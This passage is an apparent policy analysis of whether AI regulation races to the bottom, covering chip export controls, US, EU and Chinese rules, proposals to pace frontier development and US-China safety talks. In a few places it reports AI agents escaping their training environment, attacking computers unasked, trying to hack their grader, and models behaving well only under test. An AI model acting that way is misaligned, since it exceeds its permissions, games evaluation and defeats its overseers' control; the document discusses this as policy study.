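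A detained ship earns nothing, so a flag with a bad record began to cost owners money. Liberia and the Marshall Islands improved and have spent years on the list of good performers. Their registers are still cheap, and they still let owners avoid taxes and hire foreign crews, so the inspections removed only part of the advantage of registering there. Countries with large markets also raised standards by acting alone. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, the United States passed a law in 1990 that required double hulls on oil tankers visiting its ports, and an international rule followed two years later.

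Port inspections only work on ships that enter the port. Old tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil now sail under obscure or even false flags and avoid European harbours. Some AI would be out of reach for the same reason. A government can demand tests before a company sells a model to its citizens, but a model that a foreign army uses, or that a developer uses only inside its own company, is never sold to them. AI is also harder to inspect. A surveyor can find a corroded hull plate, but a model may behave well during tests and badly afterwards. And the port inspectors of 1982 had binding international standards to check ships against, which AI inspectors would not have.

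Marwala proposes a system similar to the certificates that ships carry. To sell their models, developers would have to keep auditable records of how they train, test and monitor them, and countries would recognise one another's safety certification.

### What can move

How far AI companies could follow shipping companies to countries with looser rules depends on which part of the business a rule applies to. A company can move its legal headquarters without moving much else, if both countries' laws allow it, but this only avoids rules that depend on where the headquarters is. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so a developer that wants to keep its European customers gains little by moving from Paris to Dubai. Staff are harder to move, because they need visas and have families.

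Training runs have become easier to move than Smuha's account suggests. Companies can rent chips in data centres abroad, so engineers in Beijing can train a model in Malaysia. A trained model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves) are a large file that a company can copy to another country in hours. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them.

Rules on sales are the hardest for companies to escape because customers mostly stay put. But companies can still avoid them by operating from permissive countries and reaching strict ones through intermediaries, as Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* warns.

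### The chip rule of November 2026

The clearest recent case of AI work crossing borders to get around a rule involves export controls, not safety law. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Chinese companies have been using such chips in Southeast Asian data centres instead. One provider was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American prosecutors are investigating on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

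American officials have repeatedly had to close gaps in their export controls. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even through a foreign subsidiary. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce a broader Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports, which left some doubt whether the 2023 requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) describes the resulting question of whether Chinese firms bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, confirmed that the requirement had applied all along (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

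That settled who could buy chips but not who could rent them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers renting. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is also covered.

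The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. In 2024 the American company xAI was already training on about 100,000. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work among small sites. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

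The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The estimate comes from unnamed people and describes the worst case, but a six-month delay per model is much longer than most testing rules would cause. A company in Moonshot's position would gain far more from access to American chips than from being exempted from a month of safety tests.

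Chinese developers can gain capability from abroad through distillation as well as chips. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that it could undercut the chip controls. American companies have become better at preventing it. One of The Business Times' sources said their safeguards were part of the reason Z.AI, another Chinese developer, was late with its next flagship model. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), which it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. The November rule formally abolished the abandoned Biden-era rule's export control on some model weights.

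A small permissive country would therefore find it hard to become a haven for AI companies as Liberia did for shipowners. Liberia needed little more than an office and a maritime law, but an AI haven needs chips, and Washington can largely decide who gets to use the best ones. If the least regulated serious competitor were the United States, no other government could cut it off from its own companies' chip designs. The rule is also meant to keep advanced technology from rivals, and it does little for safety directly. Whether it covers a Chinese company depends on where the company is headquartered and how much computing power it uses, not on how carefully it tests its models.

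### The pull of large markets

Strict rules can also spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because the EU has so often been the source of such rules. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest standard than several versions. Apple took this approach with its chargers.

Smuha describes a second way rules can spread, through lobbying. If country A introduces a rule, companies in country B that export to A have to comply, but their competitors who sell only in B don't. The exporters then lobby B's government to adopt the same rule so that their competitors bear the cost too. Country A's companies benefit because they have had longer to adapt. Smuha considers the GDPR one of the EU's most successful regulatory exports, partly because other countries wanted to serve its 500 million consumers. The argument depends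 on A having a large, open market, and the exporters could also lobby A to drop the rule.

AI may not work like chargers. A precaution that developers build into a model's training, such as removing weapon-making instructions from the data, comes with every copy, and training a second model without it would be expensive. Developers can easily switch off a filter or a warning label for users in other countries. Large markets are therefore more likely to spread precautions built into training than filters or labels. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Silicon Valley Effect* (2025), Chinmayi Arun describes an opposite tendency, in which AI companies experiment on vulnerable people in countries with permissive rules.

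Companies can also keep a product out of a strict market. Google left China years ago over censorship, and Lancieri and colleagues point out that Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe or not launched them there, citing legal uncertainty. The companies were mostly objecting to other kinds of law, which weakens these cases as evidence against AI safety rules. Apple blamed a European competition law when it held back its AI features in 2024, and released them in the EU the following spring. Meta's complaint was largely about whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' data.

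There is even less evidence that companies have moved to escape AI safety law. In 2021, Smuha found no good data on how easily companies could switch jurisdictions. In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues suggested that permissive American policy might invite companies to move to the United States, but they named none that had moved. Many of the leading laboratories were already there, close to their investors, engineers and chips. A European government worried about strict AI rules has had more reason to expect products to arrive late than laboratories to leave, although a delay could matter a great deal if the government wanted the product for its army.

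## Whether governments loosen their rules because of rivals

A government may drop a safety rule because it fears a rival state, even if no company threatens to leave. In 2025 and 2026, officials in Washington and Brussels cited foreign competition when they cut or delayed AI rules, while Beijing kept adding both rules and subsidies. Officials who cite a rival may also have other reasons, such as a dislike of regulation, pressure from companies, or rules that nobody is ready to apply.

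### The United States

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI a national policy and told agencies to undo anything done under the old order that stood in the way.

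Rivalry with China can't be the whole explanation. Republicans promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, saying Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Biden faced the same rival. His administration cut off China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022 and required the safety reports a year later, so a president can compete hard with China and still regulate at home.

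The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, so that states with burdensome rules might get less. But it also called for testing the most capable models for national security risks, screening customers who order synthetic DNA, and researching how AI systems work internally. Fear of a rival can therefore lead a government to do more of some kinds of safety work, especially against threats the rival might exploit.

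Companies encouraged the government to think of regulation as a handicap. In its submission to the plan, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in law professor Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025) and asked for relief from state AI laws. It might have wanted that relief even without Chinese competition, because complying with many different state laws is expensive.

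Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override those laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to Abiri, its supporters warned of losing the AI arms race to China without it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

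When that failed too, Trump acted without Congress. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes the order he signed on 11 December 2025. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold broadband funds and other grants. Trump argued that letting the states regulate such an important industry was too risky in the race with China. The White House said it would leave alone state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

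States kept legislating, and by June 2026 they had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, some of them from Republicans. ABC News found no sign that the White House had sued a state or withheld money from one. California and New York had passed laws in 2025 that require developers of the most advanced models to plan how to prevent catastrophes such as a biological attack. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require independent auditors as well.

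The federal proposals of 2026 had mixed aims:

- In June, two members of the House, one from each party, proposed overriding state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
- In July, the administration aimed a proposal at Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had already repealed. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a dispute about politics more than about China.
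- In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state laws but also make AI companies legally responsible for taking care and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A single national rulebook could therefore be stricter than the state laws it replaces. Twenty-six state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September for comprehensive rules on AI development, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

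The dispute was still going on at the end of November 2026. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested every federal attempt since the December order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). If EPIC is right, only Congress can override them. By then, a leading developer in California probably had more binding safety duties than when Trump took office, although the federal government had tried to reduce them.

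The strongest American evidence that rivalry holds back regulation is Trump's response in September 2026 to a series of safety failures at AI companies. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that he resisted calls for stricter rules and claimed that they could let China overtake the United States. At the time he was taking advice from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells more chips when companies build AI faster.

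Two weeks later, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the name he had just told federal agencies to use for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page agreement under which the companies police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", so no court can enforce it. The text also mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves him room to change his mind.

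Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests a simpler reason for the lack of federal rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential*: AI advances much faster than political institutions can act. His explanation fits Congress, which has debated AI for years without passing a general law, but not the White House, which acted quickly to stop the states from regulating AI.

### The European Union

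The EU has delayed some of its AI rules without abandoning them. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, were to take on new duties on 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the date was 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates:

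| Duties for high-risk AI | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Commission's main reason was practical. The bodies that write technical standards were late, and without standards companies couldn't tell exactly how to comply. Several member states had also not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules.

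Competition also influenced the European Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act. In a 2024 report for the Commission, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of its regulations. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the act. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs over European technology laws. The Commission refused a pause that month but proposed a delay four months later.

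Europeans mainly feared losing growth and investment. The delay does little to help anyone reach AGI sooner, because it applies to software that sorts job applications, while the duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks, began on schedule in August 2025. The deal of May 2026 also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. A government that only wanted to catch up with its rivals would have weakened the rules on the most capable models first.

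### China

Chinese companies have needed permission to launch a public chatbot since August 2023, although American officials often talk as if China left its AI developers alone. Under rules on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. By March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label text, images, audio and video made by AI. Many of the rules concern political content, but others protect personal data and children.

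The Chinese government also supports the industry. In January 2025 it set up an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, and in August it published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that Beijing used its earlier campaign against internet companies to push them toward core technologies such as AI. A government can thus compete by using regulation to direct companies toward the work it considers most important.

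Competition may also have softened China's rules. The 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate and fix a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final version dropped the deadline and required only that companies take effective steps to improve the data. It also exempted research and internal systems that the public can't use, so a laboratory can build a very capable model for its own use without seeking approval.

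China's rules therefore show that the rival is not unregulated, but they are weaker evidence that it takes as many precautions against a catastrophe. A chatbot that never criticises the government could still help someone make a weapon. The American states that passed laws on catastrophic risks regulate fewer things than China does, but they go further on the dangers that matter most in a safety race.

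Whether premise 3 holds, that some state will regulate less than its rivals do, depends on which rules one compares. The three governments have not all moved toward having no rules, contrary to what a simple race to the bottom would predict. The United States best supports the premise, because its president named a rival when he refused new rules. But party politics and lobbying also pushed against new rules there, and individual US states moved toward more regulation.

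### The case that deregulation defeats itself

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Others had already criticised the idea of an AI race, but Abiri accepts that countries compete and argues that deregulation makes all of them more vulnerable, rather than safer. He calls this result "mutually assured deregulation". He says the belief persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories.

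Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation to gain a lead in AI makes sense only if the lead lasts, regulation slows a country down considerably, and being ahead without safeguards improves security overall. He rejects all three premises.

Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, a country that gives up safety gains only a few months' lead. A country could also spend a month on testing without falling behind for good.

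A lead of a few months could matter much more once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Suppose two countries are six months apart when this begins, and the leader's research then runs at three times the normal speed. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has done another eighteen months' worth of research. This assumes that the follower can't copy the leader's work, but Chinese companies have often managed to do so.

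A small gap also makes a safety race more dangerous, as the 2013 race model showed. Abiri's evidence suggests that deregulation is a poor national strategy, but it also helps explain why governments find deregulation tempting.

Abiri's evidence on whether regulation slows a country down comes partly from companies' reports that well-designed oversight makes their work smoother, and partly from environmental law. He cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. He also credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD.

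Carmakers, however, had years to adapt, and none expected a three-month lead to win it the market permanently. The argument also covers only well-designed rules, and the EU had to delay its duties for high-risk systems because the standards weren't ready. Some safety rules are meant to slow developers down. Abiri's evidence applies well to audits and disclosure, which could reassure customers, but not to a rule that makes a company wait before using its newest model.

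Abiri groups the security dangers of getting ahead in AI without safeguards by when they would arise. In the near term, deregulation makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later, AI could guide small groups through designing and spreading a biological weapon, which used to require a state laboratory. In the long term, countries that race to AGI could build systems they can't control.

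A defender of deregulation can answer that American rules don't bind foreign developers. If a Chinese company publishes a model that can help make a weapon, an American attacker can download it, and the United States will have slowed its own companies for little benefit. This is a good objection to relying only on rules for developers, but it is weaker against some of the safeguards Abiri wants to keep, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which can stop a dangerous buyer no matter which model gave the instructions.

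Loss of control is the hardest case for Abiri's argument. He concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play", but a country that regulates alone can't stop its rivals from continuing. If a rival's uncontrollable AI would harm everyone, that country is still in danger. It does avoid adding a second uncontrollable system, and it may make its rival less anxious to hurry.

### A democratic lead as a safety measure

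Amodei supports stricter AI regulation but disagrees with Abiri about the value of being ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also believes that developers can make AI safe and that its benefits are too great to give up.

Amodei wants democracies to hold a lead partly because a dictatorship with the most powerful AI could use it against its own people and other countries. A democracy with a long lead could also use some of that time to make AI safer, as in the race model. He therefore wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his January 2026 argument that China is several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, and that the critical period for powerful AI will probably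 fall within those years.

Amodei also thinks a leading company can make its competitors more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, though the evidence is his own account of his company's success. He says a company has more of this influence when it leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

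China objects to having to stay behind in AI. After Amodei repeated his call for chip controls in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News. Global Times, a state newspaper, called his proposals "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Chinese officials have also accused the United States of trying to build an AI monopoly. Amodei and Beijing both have an interest in the outcome, since chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and Beijing wants the chips.

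The objection matters even if Beijing makes it for selfish reasons. Amodei wants China to help slow AI worldwide while the United States keeps China from catching up. Chinese leaders would have to trust a country that openly intends to stay ahead of them, and they might see the controls as a reason to hurry. But they have not ruled out cooperation. In the same week, the former ambassador Cui Tiankai told a security conference in Beijing that the need for it was growing.

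The lead is also short compared with the time Amodei wants. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. In the second essay, he says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Even if they spent the whole lead on safety, they would gain a year at most, and China would then be level with them. Chip controls might lengthen the lead, but two years of extra safety work would probably also require China to slow down.

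Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a stronger version of this objection. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan used. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, so a deal with China is probably necessary. The American lead could provide a good part of a slowdown lasting a year or two, but if ten years are necessary, the lead hardly matters except as something to bargain with.

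### Slowing down while competing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The statement says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is useful evidence about the race because the signers work in it and would mostly profit if it continued.

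Amodei called for a slowdown two months later. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

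His September plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

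Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with such evaluators. It could do this alone because inspections slow a company down much less than a pause would. Amodei considers the later steps harder, and some agreements between companies to slow down would need government help because of legal obstacles.

The other companies have promised less. OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined Anthropic in signing the White House accord, which calls for checks on how companies develop AI, through outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu describes the terms as permission to press ahead. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development.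 Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

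Amodei proposed a law that would make all frontier companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Forecasters have estimated how much these measures would delay powerful AI:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
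| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock (2026) made the last two estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

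Similar reasoning helps explain how a six-week delay can set research back by only two or three days. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the missing model would have made that research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days would then set the company back about two and a half days. Researchers can also use the time to find better training methods, so the run that starts in January may produce a better model than one started in November.

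The estimate is a median from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much safety work Anthropic did in the meantime. If the company used the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, the benefit could be far greater than three days of delay, because a theft could eliminate the lead that Amodei wants to use for safety.

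Slowing down can still be worthwhile despite an effect of only two or three days. In the same group's forecasts, even a 14-day wait achieves several times as much if a company keeps it up, because it then affects every new model. This suggests that rules on how companies use AI in research may matter more than when a single training run starts. Gan's model also suggests that one laboratory slowing down alone would achieve only a small part of what a common rule would.

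Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because customers may have to wait six weeks longer for the next product while the research behind later ones hardly slows. In that case, Anthropic gave up some commercial advantage but very little of its progress toward more powerful AI, so the delay is only modest evidence that a company can resist competition.

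Some critics think Anthropic gave up far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) replies that Anthropic is also making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

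Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would try to slow China down and resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it, so China's pace would still limit how slowly the United States could go.

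## What current international talks and agreements require

A deal with China would let the United States slow down without falling behind, but most of what governments now call cooperation on AI asks much less of them. It comes in five grades:

| Grade | What governments do | Effect on the reward for going faster |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Meet and exchange views | None directly, though it may lower enmity |
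| Warning each other | Report dangerous incidents quickly | Very little, since both sides can go on building as fast as before |
| Sharing test methods | Show each other how they check models for dangers | A small reduction, because testing takes less time and skipping it gains less |
| Accepting common limits | Promise to follow the same restriction | A large reduction if both keep the promise |
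| Enforcing the limits | Check for cheating and penalise it | Cheating stops paying, if the checks are good enough |

Suppose a safety test delays a model by eight weeks, and a rival's method would cut the delay to five. A country that skips the test would then gain five weeks instead of eight. If both countries promise to run the test, neither falls behind, but a country that secretly breaks its promise gets five weeks ahead. Enforcement is meant to remove the temptation to cheat. It depends on verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it.

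Governments don't have to go through the grades in order. Two leaders can agree on a limit in an afternoon, even if their officials have never compared tests.

The European Union's AI Act binds 27 countries, and the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts military and national security uses, and those countries aren't competing with one another for military power. The United States and China have no comparable agreement.

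### Two accounts of one agreement

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 (Sun, 2026, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*). They discussed risks and global governance. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This limit was narrow, and neither side could check whether the other was following it.

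The talks resumed under Trump. *Why AI cooperation between China and the US matters* (Ma, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that after he visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two countries would launch a dialogue on AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says the two governments discussed the idea in May but did not formalise it. This vagueness suited both governments, which gave different accounts of the summit. Washington advertised business deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, according to *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026).

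On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. Four days later, just before Xi's visit to the White House, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted them.

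The US and Chinese governments both published statements on 26 September. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) gives the Chinese version, as does Abiri's Caixin opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

| | American version | Chinese version |
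|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |

The two versions match on almost everything except the name. The name could matter in a dispute, because a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident could say that the system involved was not a superintelligence.

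The two governments differed more in how they described the agreement afterwards. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Chinese foreign ministry said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). China, then, sees the dialogue as one part of a wider system that the White House doesn't want.

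### Which incidents count

Neither the U.S. nor China has said publicly what would count as an incident. It is also unclear what kind of notice each would give the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By mid-November, they still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

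The accidents of summer 2026 show why the reporting threshold matters. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their training environment and attacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists similar cases involving models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot. If governments had to report only threats to the other country's national security, the United States might not have had to tell China about the Hugging Face attack, or China to tell the United States about Moonshot's model. Both cases would count if governments had to report any model that escapes its developer's control.

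Some influential people in China seem to want the broader rule. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that China and the United States first agree on what a major risk is and what behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. They would also decide what happens to a government that doesn't report, which would add some enforcement to a warning system. The commentary isn't an official Chinese position, but its writer had spoken to someone involved in the negotiations, who said the two sides planned to discuss specific problems in November.

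Governments also can't share information about an accident until they learn of it, and the companies that build AI will usually know first. Lim and Kok point out that the plan does not involve these companies. American law only partly fills this gap. California's 2025 law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or one day if people are in imminent danger. A group of agents that spreads between computers could do most of its damage well within 15 days.

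### What happened in November

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The United States already does this with its allies through a ten-member network of government AI institutes, which includes Britain, Japan and the EU. Its members have tested the same models together and compared results. China isn't a member, so an exchange with Beijing would be a real step beyond warnings.

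It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Five days later, Caixin still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. By the end of November, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session or a shared testing method. Officials may have met privately or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

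The leaders' meeting produced two statements about limits, both from the American side. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails on superintelligence would be good, but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a small change from September, when he expected no guardrails at all. The same day, he told the other leaders that he opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

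Bessent made the other, more specific statement the next day. He said Trump and Xi both accept that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

A rule that humans must be involved in every military decision is stricter than one that covers only major actions. A ship's defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an officer would break the first rule but would probably be allowed under the second. The word "involved" is vague, because it covers both an officer who studies a target for an hour and one who approves a computer's list of 50 targets in a minute.

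Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. In principle, the understanding gives each army less to gain from removing slow human approval, as long as the other keeps it. But neither army can tell whether the other is keeping its word, because a drone strike looks the same from the outside whether or not a person approved it. The understanding also covers only how armies use AI, not how fast either country develops it.

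Bessent said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Whether warnings can lead to more

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at a Singapore research institute, says in Lim and Kok's article that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change." He thinks a warning system would be easy to set up but doubts that the two governments would use it well. Events in November support his view of competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced the rule restricting Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres, and it took effect on the day the leaders met.

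Earlier hotlines have a poor record too. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. The two governments had working phone lines both times, but a government in a crisis may want to show anger or find out more before it says anything.

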